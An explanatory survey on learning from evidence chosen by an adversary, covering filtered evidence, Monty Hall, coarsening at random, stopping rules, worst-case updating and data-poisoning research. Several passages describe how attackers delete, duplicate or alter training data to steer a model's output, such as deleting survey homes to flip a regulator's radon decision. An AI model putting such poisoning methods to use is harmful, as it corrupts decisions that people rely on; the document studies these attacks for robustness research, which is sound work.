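# Learning from evidence chosen by an adversary: what has been studied and what has not

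## The problem: evidence that someone chose for you to see

Learning from adversarially chosen evidence is the problem of deciding what to believe when someone who may want you to be wrong chooses the evidence you see. An investor reads the returns that a fund manager chose to publish. A bank trains a credit model on records that one of its applicants has altered. In both cases, a sender decides what a learner sees, and the learner uses it to update beliefs or fit a model. A sender who wants the learner to go wrong is an adversary, and a cautious learner may plan for an adversary without knowing the sender's motive. Economists, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have written about this situation, mostly in separate literatures and with different assumptions about what the adversary can do.

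*Deception by cherry picking*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and probability, describes a coin that lands heads either one time in three or two times in three. The learner knows these are the two possibilities, but not that the coin favours tails. Someone tosses it 2,000 times, and a person who wants to mislead the learner shows them 100 of the tosses, 70 of them heads, hoping they will assume the sample is random. Nothing the learner is shown is false. A coin that favours tails still gives several hundred heads in 2,000 tosses, so it is easy to find 70. A learner who assumes the sample is random will be almost certain that the coin favours heads.

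However, the contributor thinks that 100 consecutive tosses that came up mostly heads would count in favour of the heads-leaning coin, even if a suspected manipulator supplied them, because a set of consecutive tosses is short to describe and leaves little room for picking. The contributor conjectures that the learner can take the evidence at face value and then subtract a penalty equal to the length of the shortest description of the sample. The post ends by asking whether anyone knows "the theory of how to update on evidence provided by adversaries", if there is one.

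One reader answered that the forum called this filtered evidence, and pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. Another thought that the forum's earlier writing had touched on the issue without resolving it. Yudkowsky's essay explains why the right conclusion depends on how the speaker chooses what to say. Most of the difficulty in the coin case arises because the learner has no idea how the speaker chose.

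### Bayes' rule and the selection rule

The usual account of learning from evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the observation doesn't change the odds.

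Suppose you are viewing a flat that you think is equally likely to be good or bad. Eight in ten former tenants of a good flat would recommend it, compared with four in ten for a bad flat. You happen to meet a former tenant on the stairs, and they recommend the flat. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, so the odds that the flat is good rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability rises from a half to two thirds.

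Now suppose that you meet nobody, and the landlord, who has letters from ten former tenants, hands you one that recommends the flat. The letter is genuine. But if the landlord always produces a favourable letter when there is one, you have learned only that at least one of the ten tenants liked the place. That is practically certain for a good flat, and its probability for a bad flat is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.994. The likelihood ratio is about 1.006, so the letter is almost worthless as evidence. If the landlord had been unable to produce a favourable letter, the ratio would have been (0.2 / 0.6)¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1 against the flat being good.

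The selection rule is the procedure that turns what the sender knows into what the learner sees. Naive conditioning means updating on a fact as if the learner had come across it by chance, ignoring that someone chose to show it. Yudkowsky's remedy is to keep only the possible worlds in which a speaker following a certain procedure would have made the statement, which may not include every world in which the statement is true. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) makes the same diagnosis more formally. It attributes the error to conditioning within a space of possibilities too small to represent the sender's choice, rather than to conditioning itself.

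That advice is sound for a tenant who knows how the landlord behaves. The same favourable letter would carry a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.64 = 1.5 if the landlord had only two letters to choose from, and 2 if the landlord had picked it from the pile at random.

### What the adversary may be able to do

The landlord can only hide true evidence. Economists study this power in disclosure games, where a sender has hard evidence, which the receiver can verify, and tries to influence the receiver by leaving some of it out. It matters which omissions the sender can make. In many models, the sender may reveal any subset of the evidence. In the central example of *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a fund manager can omit only the early part of a trading record, so however long a record investors see, they cannot rule out a worse beginning. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping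 Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of people who each pass evidence to a successor and gain if the successor is optimistic. As it becomes nearly certain that messages get through, everyone ends up concealing all signals except the most favourable.

Statisticians study deletion too, but they limit how much the adversary can delete. One of the adversaries in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reads the whole dataset and blanks out a fraction ε of the points. This contamination fraction is the share of the data that the adversary controls. The sender in the LessWrong case hides a larger share, 1,900 of 2,000 tosses, which would be an ε of 0.95. The statistician can also see the blanks and count them, whereas a tenant usually doesn't know how many letters were held back.

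An adversary may also add true evidence. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) consider a learner who must infer a classification rule from labelled examples. Their adversary looks at a random sample, adds correctly labelled examples of its own choosing, and shuffles the combined set. They prove that this makes all the known optimal methods for yes-or-no classification fall short of their usual accuracy. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) let an attacker delete some true observations and duplicate others, so that no false number enters the dataset but some of the true ones count several times.

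An adversary can go further and alter or invent evidence. In the older model from robust statistics, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, data come from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the honest source and Q can be any distribution. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) compares this with a harsher model that has since become standard, in which we can imagine an adversary who reads the honest sample and then replaces any fraction ε of it with whatever does the most damage.

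The newer model is harsher because the adversary can react to the data. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before acting, while an oblivious one has to commit beforehand. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) covers most of these powers with a single definition. Each possible change of a data point x into y has a cost, which is infinite if the rules forbid the change, and the adversary can make any changes whose average cost over the sample is at most 1. If every change costs 1/ε, the adversary can alter at most a fraction ε of the points. If only label changes have a finite cost, the adversary can only mislabel points, and if a point can only turn into "missing", the adversary can only delete points.

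Their main theorem is that any method that withstands the oblivious version of an adversary can be made to withstand the adaptive version by collecting a larger sample and running the method on a random part of it. In their general bound, the size of this larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. The learner must also be able to ask for more data under the same cap on corruption, which somebody looking at 100 hand-picked tosses cannot do.

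An adversary may also know which question the learner will face. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get one application approved. (Poisoning means changing the data a model learns from to change its output.) The applicant doesn't care what the bank's model does with anyone else's application.

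### What the learner may know

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by several factors, including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The learner's knowledge matters at least as much in deciding what to believe.

A learner is best off knowing the selection rule. Zack M. Davis argues in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, another LessWrong essay, that selective reporting never misleads a Bayesian who knows the reporter's rule, but that the same reports can badly mislead one who is mistaken about the rule. A Bayesian who knows the rule can still be unlucky, but will assign the right probabilities given the information received.

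A learner who doesn't know the sender's rule for choosing evidence may still know what the sender wants, as disclosure games assume. A landlord who wants to let the flat will show the best letter available, so the tenant can work out the rule from the motive, provided that the tenant is right about the motive and the landlord acts on it competently.

In robust statistics, the learner needs only an upper limit on ε and some assumption about how the honest data behave, and doesn't have to know anything about motive. The results depend heavily on that limit, which has to come from outside the data.

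A learner may not know how the sender chooses between messages, but still know the initial probabilities and which messages were possible, and trust that the message is true. Without even that much, the learner would have no likelihood ratio to put into Bayes' rule. Van Ommen and colleagues model this situation as a game in which the sender picks messages to make the learner's predictions as bad as possible. They admit that such senders are rare, since a newspaper wants sales and a company wants to look good. But a learner who prepares for the worst sender has a limit on expected loss that holds for every other sender too.

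### What counts as success

Researchers also disagree, usually without saying so, about the learner's goal. A Bayesian wants a correct posterior, meaning one that matches the frequencies that would appear if the whole episode, including the sender's part, were repeated many times. Van Ommen and colleagues settle for a worst-case guarantee. They choose a loss function, which scores a prediction against the truth, and keep the expected loss below a fixed level whatever the selection rule. A statistician estimating a mean wants the estimate to be close to the true value. Learning theorists, including Larsen and colleagues, usually measure the probability that the learned rule misclassifies a fresh case from the original, untampered source. A regulator or a buyer may only care about making the right decision.

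*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) shows that protecting the data from one county does not guarantee the right decision about a home there. Its experiment uses a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. A hypothetical regulator must decide whether to order work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and on the full data the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188 in the same units, so the regulator should order it. The attacker, say a developer who would rather not pay, knows the regulator's model and priorities and can delete homes from the survey, but none in Lake County. Because the model uses data from all the counties to estimate radon in each one, deleting seven homes elsewhere lowers the expected health cost for the Lake County home to about 1,976, and the regulator does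 nothing.

The estimate moved by less than 10 percent. A method guaranteed to keep it within 10 percent of its clean value would have met that guarantee, and the regulator would still have made the wrong choice. The damage is also modest when measured by expected loss, which on the full data is 188 higher for doing nothing than for doing the work. The attack succeeded completely only when judged by whether the regulator made the right decision. A large change in the estimate can also leave the decision unchanged. If the expected health cost had been 10,000, an attacker could have halved it without changing what the regulator did. Naveiro and colleagues picked Lake County because the decision there was close, so the experiment doesn't show how often seven deletions would be enough elsewhere.

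The table sets out the usual assumptions of five research traditions. Individual papers depart from them.

| Tradition | What the adversary or sender may do | What the learner knows | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure games | Withhold true evidence, but not lie | The sender's aim and the possible omissions | Correct posterior, if the sender acts on that aim |
| Worst-case updating | Choose any true message from a fixed list | The initial probabilities and the list of messages | Bounded worst-case loss |
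| Robust statistics | Delete, add or replace a fraction ε of the data, often after seeing it | A limit on ε and some facts about honest data | Small estimation error |
| Learning theory | Add correctly labelled examples, or replace a fraction of the sample | The set of candidate rules and, for replacement, a limit on the fraction | Few mistakes on fresh cases, or on one targeted case |
| Bayesian robustness | Delete or duplicate a limited number of true observations | A prior and a model of honest data | A posterior or a decision that barely changes |

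## Updating when the selection rule is known

A learner who knows the selection rule can apply Yudkowsky's remedy quantitatively. The likelihood ratio should compare the probability under each hypothesis that a sender following the rule would make the report. A ratio based instead on the probability that the report is true can favor the opposite hypothesis.

### Ten coin flips

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and a learner who thinks these equally likely. A speaker flips the coin ten times and announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability of a heads-biased coin "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. The essay gives no figures, but they are easy to work out.

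If the speaker chose those three positions before looking, and would also have reported tails, the learner can treat the reported flips as if it had observed them itself. Each head is twice as probable with the heads-biased coin, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the probability of that coin rises from 1/2 to 8/9.

If the speaker always lists every head, the learner also knows that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so the likelihood ratio is 2³ / 2⁷ = 1/16, and the probability falls to 1/17, or about 0.06.

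The speaker may instead pick three heads at random whenever there are at least three, and otherwise stay silent. The positions named then make no difference, because every set of three is equally likely under either coin. The learner learns only that the ten flips included at least three heads. This has probability 58,848/59,049 (about 0.997) for the heads-biased coin and 41,385/59,049 (about 0.70) for the other. The likelihood ratio is 1.42, and the posterior for the heads-biased coin is about 0.59.

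Yudkowsky introduces the problem with a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but may leave out anything. In the comments on the original posting of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief in the diamond should rise with each point in the box's favour, since the arguer hasn't run out yet, and then drop sharply when the arguer stops. The same pattern appears in the coin example if the speaker reads out all the heads one at a time, in random order. The probability that the coin is heads-biased rises from 0.5 to 0.504, 0.53 and 0.59 with the first three heads, then drops to 0.06 if the speaker says that there are no more.

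One reader pointed out that it matters why the arguer stops. If lightning kills the arguer before the first point, the silence isn't evidence of a shortage of good points, and the listener's probability should stay at about a half. The same reader noted that a run of weak points is a bad sign even before the arguer finishes, because people usually give their best points first.

The learner still has to take filtered evidence into account. Three heads picked at random are still weak evidence for the heads-biased coin. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing an opponent's argument because it is one-sided. Someone who already knows the strongest arguments for their own view has no reason to infer that the opponent is hiding others they haven't heard.

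### Monty Hall

In Yudkowsky's version of the Monty Hall problem, a game show puts $100,000 in one of three rooms. The contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room, and the contestant may then switch to door 3. Naive conditioning rules out door 2 and gives doors 1 and 3 a probability of one half each. Whether those probabilities are correct depends on the rule the host follows when opening a door.

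| Host's rule | Chance of seeing door 2 opened on an empty room, if the money is behind door 1 | The same chance, if the money is behind door 3 | Posterior for door 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, at random if there are two | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | Switch |
| Always opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Either |
| Opens an empty room, at random, only if the contestant picked the money | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Stay |

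Under the first rule, the host must open door 2 if the money is behind door 3, but opens it only half the time if the money is behind door 1. So when he opens door 2, the money is twice as likely to be behind door 3 as behind door 1.

Even within that rule, the posterior depends on how the host chooses when he could open either door. If he opens door 2 with probability q in that case, then after he opens it the posterior for door 1 is q / (1 + q), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. Switching therefore never lowers the chance of winning, but a contestant who doesn't know q needs a worst-case method or a further assumption to deal with the exact probability. A reader of the essay thought that refusing to switch is defensible when nobody has told the contestant the host's rule, since a host who offers a switch may have something to gain from it.

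### When naive conditioning is correct

Naive conditioning gave the right answer for the speaker who fixed the positions in advance and for the host who always opens door 2. Statisticians have a general condition for when it works, called coarsening at random. Heitjan and Rubin (1991) introduced the condition in *Ignorability and Coarse Data* to establish when an analyst can ignore the process that made the data coarse. Coarse data narrow down a value without giving it exactly, as rounded numbers and missing entries do.

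Treat a report as a set U of outcomes that it leaves possible. Coarsening at random requires that, for each report U, the sender is equally likely to make it under every outcome in U:

P(report U | outcome w) = P(report U | outcome w′) for all w and w′ in U that have positive prior probability

The posterior for each outcome is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of the report given that outcome. If that probability is the same for every outcome in U, it cancels and leaves the prior restricted to U, which is the result of naive conditioning.

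*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, proves that updating on a report's content while ignoring how it was chosen is guaranteed to be correct, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible reports never overlap. If a questionnaire asks for a decade of birth, each birth year leads to one possible answer, so the person filling it in has nothing to choose. When reports overlap, some outcomes let the sender choose between them, and that choice can carry information.

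A die example from van Ommen and colleagues shows how naive conditioning goes wrong. A sender rolls a fair die and must report either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the result is 3 or 4, both reports are true, and the sender tosses a coin to choose between them. When the learner hears {1, 2, 3, 4}, naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But in 6,000 rolls, the sender will make this report about 3,000 times, and only about 500 of those rolls will be 3s, because the sender gives the other report for about half of the 3s. The correct probability of a 3 is therefore 1/6.

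A different rule for choosing wouldn't solve the problem. The sender has to report {1, 2, 3, 4} on a 1 and {3, 4, 5, 6} on a 5. Coarsening at random would therefore require the sender always to make the first report on a 3 and also always to make the second, which is impossible.

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. Opening door 2 amounts to reporting "door 1 or door 3", and opening door 3 amounts to reporting "door 1 or door 2", so the two reports overlap at door 1. When the host opens door 2, the naive answer of a half is right only if he opens that door whenever he can. But a host who follows that rule opens door 3 only when the money is behind door 2, so the naive answer is wrong in that case. Grünwald and Halpern show that with two possible reports, the condition can hold for both only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.

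The condition can hold even when reports overlap. For example, if there are three possible reports and exactly two are true in every outcome, it holds when the sender picks each true report with probability 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern also describe a simple procedure that always satisfies it, in which the sender chooses a question without regard to the facts and then answers it truthfully. This is why it was safe to take the speaker who chose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance at face value. An adversary usually looks at the facts before deciding what to reveal.

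A learner may be unable to tell from the reports alone which kind of sender it faces. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any pattern of report frequencies is compatible with coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern reply that this compatibility may require giving zero probability to outcomes that the learner considered possible. For example, an even split in the die reports could fit coarsening at random if the die never landed on 3 or 4. The learner can reject that explanation only by knowing something beyond the reports, such as that the die is fair.

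### What a sender still can't do

A learner who knows the rule has some protection even against a hostile sender. Before the sender speaks, the learner's average posterior, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each report is, must equal the prior. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, derives this in a few lines. If H is a hypothesis and R is the event that the sender makes some report, then

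P(H) = P(H | R) × P(R) + P(H | not R) × P(not R)

This is the law of total probability, and it extends to any number of possible reports. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case with two hypotheses about a process that has just produced five successes in a row. One hypothesis is that the chance of success is exactly a half, and the other is that it could be anything from 0 to 1. The five successes have raised the probability of the second hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.84. Another success, which the analyst now expects with probability 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, and a failure, with probability 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. Weighted by their chances of occurring, these two values average to the current 0.84.

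The learner's average belief also stays at the prior of 0.5 when the speaker names three heads at random whenever possible. The learner expects such a report with probability 0.849, and it would raise the probability of a heads-biased coin to 0.587. Silence has probability 0.151 and would lower it to 0.011. A naive learner, who takes the three heads at face value and ignores silence, moves to 8/9 after a report and stays at 1/2 otherwise, for an average of 0.83. The speaker can raise this learner's average belief only because the learner uses the wrong likelihoods.

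A learner who becomes more confident when the sender speaks must become less confident when the sender could have spoken but didn't. Yudkowsky uses witch trials to illustrate the mistake of counting opposite observations as evidence for the same conclusion. In 1631, the priest Friedrich Spee complained that accusers treated an evil life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof too, reasoning that witches try to appear virtuous.

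The protection holds only on average over everything the learner thinks possible, including both coins. Suppose the coin favours tails and the speaker knows this. A learner who saw all ten flips would, on average, give the heads-biased coin a probability of 0.20. If the speaker names three random heads where possible, the average is 0.41. The learner has made no error, but withholding the other flips has kept the learner's probability much closer to its starting point of 0.5.

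A sender can also affect how often the learner's belief crosses an important threshold. If the learner starts at 0.5 and knows the sender's rule, the probability that their belief reaches 0.9 or above is at most 5/9, because otherwise their average belief after updating would exceed 0.5. The sender can still vary the probability within that limit, and economists study senders who choose their rule with this in mind. If the learner is mistaken about the rule or the prior, their average belief after updating is no longer guaranteed to equal their starting belief.

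### Why stopping rules are different

Yudkowsky's *Beautiful Probability* seems to contradict the advice to consider how the evidence reached you. In its example, taken from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, two medical researchers test the same treatment. One decided beforehand to stop after 100 patients. The other had staked their reputation on the treatment and decided to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60 percent. Both stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. Yudkowsky argues, following Jaynes, that the two results are equally good evidence, because the researchers' private intentions don't affect whether patients recover.

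Surely the second researcher is a sender with a motive? Yes, and the learner can take the researcher's rule fully into account. It just cancels. The probability that the experiment produces a particular sequence of cures and failures and then ends is

P(sequence | cure rate) × P(stopping there | sequence)

The second factor depends only on the sequence, all of which the learner can see, so it is the same under every hypothesis about the cure rate. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) gives this factoring in general form, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the idea to George Barnard's work in the late 1940s. A stopping rule makes convenient results more common, but as *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains, it does so under both hypotheses and leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged.

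An experimenter who reports all the data therefore can't fool a Bayesian by keeping the stopping rule secret. The rule does matter for p-values, which depend on what else the experiment might have produced. A researcher who keeps collecting data also can't count on ever getting a convincing result. If the true cure rate is 50 percent, the likelihood ratio for 70 percent over 50 percent has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, however many patients the researcher treats.

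The requirement to report all the data separates this case from the clever arguer. A reader of *Beautiful Probability* imagined a third researcher, who treats patients in batches of 100 and publishes a batch only if more than 60 recover. Otherwise, the researcher scraps the batch and starts what is technically a new study. Suppose the published batch has 70 cures. At face value, this result favours a cure rate of 70 percent over one of 50 percent by about 3,700 to 1. But a batch passes the threshold about 98 percent of the time at the higher rate and about 1.8 percent of the time at the lower one. A researcher who keeps going until a batch passes will eventually publish at either rate, so passing is not evidence about the cure rate. Removing the contribution of passing leaves a ratio of about 67 to 1.

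This researcher's decision to publish also depends only on data, but the learner can't see all of that data. The learner has to allow for any batches that may have been discarded. There would probably be dozens if the cure rate were 50 percent and none if it were 70, so the factor no longer cancels. The same reader described a similar problem across laboratories, where one of twenty researchers gets a good result and nobody hears from the other nineteen.

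The same distinction applies when learners select from their own data. The statistician Philip Dawid observed in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on whether the analyst chose the quantity of interest in advance or noticed it in the data. Senn (2008) describes the analysis as "penetrating but also rather disturbing", because frequentist statisticians generally accept that choosing the quantity after seeing the data requires a correction. Dawid's point relies on the posterior already using all the data, so it doesn't help someone who has only the part that another person selected.

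*Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) argues that stopping rules can still matter to a Bayesian who is setting a policy, if the policy influences which stopping rules experimenters choose. For example, a regulator who promises to approve any drug that reaches a certain posterior may encourage companies to design trials that reach it more often. This gives the regulator a reason to change the policy, but not to interpret a finished and fully reported trial differently.

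### What a computer could work out

The learner in all these examples knew the rule. A learner who is unsure can assign a probability to each possible rule and update those probabilities together with the other unknowns. In the ten-flip example, suppose the speaker is equally likely to have chosen three positions at random before looking or to have listed every head. The report then leaves the probability of a heads-biased coin at about 0.51, because the two possible rules have opposite effects on the estimate that almost cancel.

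Abram Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that no computer program can do this in full generality, even if the speaker never lies. The post imagines a listener who hears an endless series of statements from a speaker. The claim is that the listener's beliefs cannot have all four of these properties:

- They are rich. The listener gives some probability to the speaker's listing any set of statements that a computer program could list.
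- They treat the speaker as honest. Given that the speaker claims X, the listener is certain of X.
- They are minimally consistent. For any statement X and its negation, the two probabilities add up to at most 1.
- They are computable, so that a program could calculate them.

The consistency requirement is deliberately weak. Demski's listener may miss many kinds of logical connections, as long as it never believes both a statement and its negation. Requiring perfect logic would make the result trivial, because a perfectly logical listener would know every mathematical truth, which no program can.

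The argument uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list all the theorems that follow from these axioms, though the list never ends. But no program that gives an answer for every statement can separate those the axioms prove from those they disprove, even if either answer is accepted for statements the axioms leave open.

Suppose the speaker only recites theorems of Peano arithmetic, in an order that a simple program could produce. A rich listener initially gives this hypothesis some probability. It predicts every remark correctly, while other hypotheses eventually make mistakes and lose probability, so at some point its probability passes 1/2. Under this hypothesis, the speaker will eventually state every theorem. The listener must therefore think it more likely than not that the speaker will claim any given theorem and, since the speaker is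 honest, that the theorem is true.

If the axioms disprove a statement, its negation is a theorem, so the listener gives the negation a probability above 1/2. By minimal consistency, the statement must then have a probability below 1/2. A program that could calculate the listener's probabilities could therefore separate provable statements from disprovable ones by checking whether each probability is above or below 1/2. No program can do that, so no program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

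Surprisingly, even with a simple speaker, the listener may be unable to work out everything the speaker will eventually say, even if the listener can predict the next remark perfectly.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches a proof. In the notes at the end of *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski writes that the richness assumption may need strengthening, so that the listener gives positive probability to one particular order of theorems and not just to the speaker listing them in some order. A reader thought the original assumption already covered this, because a positive probability of listing the theorems must include a positive probability of listing them in some particular order, and Demski agreed.

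Some readers thought there was no paradox. One objected that a speaker could obviously produce a contradiction by claiming X and then its negation. Demski answered that this would require the speaker to lie, whereas the listener in the argument has trouble despite being certain that the speaker is honest. Another reader asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about what the theorems are, and assign a probability of 0.01 to a true theorem that the speaker hasn't reached yet. That would be natural for a person, but the Bayesian formalism assumes that the listener has already noticed every implication of a hypothesis. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will make a claim, the listener must therefore consider the claim at least as probable as the hypothesis.

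A third reader traced the problem to honesty, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. The reader proposed a limited version that a program could handle, in which the listener trusts only what the speaker says within, for example, the next 1,000 steps. Demski found it unsatisfying that such a listener could not even conceive of a perfectly honest speaker, and called the change a radical departure from the usual treatment of filtered evidence.

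The most damaging objection was that the result has little to do with filtered evidence, and that it shows only that a listener can't foresee everything a speaker will say, whether or not the speaker is honest. Demski maintained that each assumption is harmless by itself, and that the listener's hypotheses can include a perfect model of the speaker. But Demski accepted that, as research, the post would be better framed as a result about "trollable" beliefs, beliefs about mathematics that someone can push up and down indefinitely by choosing which theorems to prove next. Sam Eisenstat had found a way of assigning probabilities that resists this, and Demski's argument suggests a limit on how much such a learner could learn.

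That concession seems right. The argument doesn't affect the coin or Monty Hall, where there are only a few possible reports and the calculation is easy. It rules out a universal program for reasoning about honest speakers, and a learner can avoid this result by giving up any one of the four properties. Demski also points to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. He expects one to learn the right response to Monty Hall, even though it conditions on a fact without information about where the fact came from, which looks like naive conditioning. Otherwise, someone could offer it a set of bets on which it was sure to lose money.

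Demski looked for a more everyday example of the difficulty and didn't find one. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply from November 2023, proposes the example of two camps of news sources, each trying to persuade the reader. Both camps include reliable sources that report selected parts of the same events, but the reader doesn't know how reliable any source is. A reader persuaded by one camp will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's, so judgements about the facts and about the sources depend on each other. Even with a clear model of how sources select their stories, inferring the events from the stories can take far more computation than predicting the stories from the events.

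## Updating when the selection rule is unknown

The die problem becomes harder when the learner doesn't know how the sender chooses. The learner still knows that the die is fair, that the sender must report either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}, and that the report is true. But on a 3 or a 4, the sender might toss a coin, always prefer the same report, or follow a more unusual rule. Each rule gives a different posterior, and the learner can't identify the rule from a single report.

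### A game against the sender

Van Ommen and colleagues look for the one answer that does best against the worst possible rule. They treat the problem as a game between a quizmaster, who is the sender, and a contestant, who is the learner. Each round goes as follows:

1. Chance picks an outcome x, with a probability p(x) that both players know.
2. The quizmaster sees x and picks a message y from a fixed list. The message must be true, so y has to contain x. The selection rule is the set of probabilities P(y | x), which give the chance of picking y when the outcome is x.
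3. The contestant sees only y and answers with a probability for each outcome, written Q(· | y).
4. A loss function L scores that answer against x.

The contestant wants the expected loss to be low, and the quizmaster wants it to be high:

expected loss = Σₓ p(x) × Σ P(y | x) × L(x, Q(· | y)), where the inner sum runs over the messages y that contain x

A common choice for L is logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the contestant gave to the true outcome. In bits, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 and a probability of 1/4 costs 2. For this loss, the quizmaster's most damaging rule satisfies a condition that mirrors coarsening at random, with outcomes and reports swapped. An outcome must be equally likely after every report that contains it:

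P(x | y) = P(x | y′) for all messages y and y′ that contain x and that the quizmaster sometimes sends

These shared probabilities must also sum to at most 1 over the outcomes in any message the quizmaster never sends. The contestant's best reply to a message the quizmaster sends is to adopt the shared probabilities.

This gives the answer to the die problem. Both messages contain 3, and if 3 has the same posterior after either one, that posterior must equal the prior, 1/6. The same is true of 4. After {1, 2, 3, 4}, that leaves 2/3 to split equally between 1 and 2, so the worst-case answer for 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

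A learner who knew that the sender tosses a coin on a 3 or a 4 would give the same answer, but here the learner doesn't need to believe that. Whichever report the sender makes, the loss is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, when the die shows 1, 2, 5 or 6, and log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, when it shows 3 or 4. The expected loss is therefore 1.92 bits under every rule. Naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers 1/4 and loses 2 bits on every roll, so in this game it does worse on average against every sender. Van Ommen and colleagues leave open how large the difference can be in other games.

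The guarantee applies to the average loss and doesn't make the probabilities correct. Suppose the sender reports {1, 2, 3, 4} whenever it is true. The correct posterior for a 3 after that report is then 1/4, not 1/6. A learner who knew the rule would have an expected loss of 1.67 bits per roll, a quarter of a bit less than a learner who didn't.

The bound covers purely hostile senders, which are rare, but also an unknown process that has no aim. Van Ommen and colleagues add that a Bayesian with a particular prior over selection rules could reach the same answers, so the method is less pessimistic than it sounds.

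### When the answer depends on the loss function

Ordinary conditioning gives the same posterior whatever the learner uses it for, but a worst-case method might not, because the most damaging selection rule could depend on how the learner measures damage. Van Ommen and colleagues show this with a four-door variant of Monty Hall. The prize is behind door 1 or door 2 with probability 1/3 each, and behind door 3 or door 4 with probability 1/6 each. The host reports either "door 1 or 2" or "door 2, 3 or 4".

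With logarithmic loss, door 2 gets a probability of 1/3 after either report. With Brier loss, which sums the squared errors of all the probabilities, door 2 gets about 0.38 after the first report and 0.28 after the second. Neither answer is the correct posterior in any absolute sense, because the learner doesn't know the selection rule.

They also prove exactly when the most damaging rule is the same, whatever the initial probabilities, for all loss functions that treat all outcomes alike and meet a mild continuity condition. Once they set aside any message that lies wholly inside another and split up any game that consists of unrelated parts, this happens if and only if the list of messages has one of two forms. In one, every message contains two outcomes. In the other, the messages form a matroid, which means that for any two messages, you can replace any outcome that only the first contains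 with some outcome that only the second contains and get a message on the list. The simplest example is a sender who always rules out exactly one outcome. The original Monty Hall problem has both forms, which may be why people discuss it without mentioning loss functions.

The two messages in the die problem have neither form. Logarithmic and Brier loss still agree because the die is fair and the messages mirror each other, but they would disagree for some loaded dice. The choice of loss matters less to a gambler who bets repeatedly, spreads all their money over the outcomes and reinvests the returns, because the answer for logarithmic loss gives the fastest growth they can guarantee, whatever the odds.

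The problem is harder when the sender can stay silent. Silence is a message that contains every outcome, and van Ommen and colleagues prove that a hostile sender never needs a message whose outcomes are all included in another. If silence is allowed in the die problem, the most damaging sender therefore never speaks, and the learner can guarantee only the loss that comes from using the prior, 2.58 bits. If the sender does report {1, 2, 3, 4}, then by their theorem for logarithmic loss, any answer that gives each of those numbers a probability of at least 1/6 meets the worst-case criterion. Giving all four 1/4 and giving 1/2 to one and 1/6 to each of the others satisfy the criterion equally well.

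### Keeping every possible rule

A learner can also keep a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon make no assumption about how the sender picks among the reports that each outcome allows. They apply Bayes' rule under every possible selection rule, and the smallest and largest results are the lower and upper probabilities.

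In the original die problem, where the sender cannot stay silent, the report {1, 2, 3, 4} leaves the probability of a 3 between 0 and 1/3. The probability is 0 if the sender always gives the other report when the roll is 3, and 1/3 if the sender gives this report whenever the roll is 3 but never when it is 4. The probability of a 1 is between 1/4 and 1/2. In Monty Hall, the method keeps the whole range from 0 to 1/2 for the contestant's first door.

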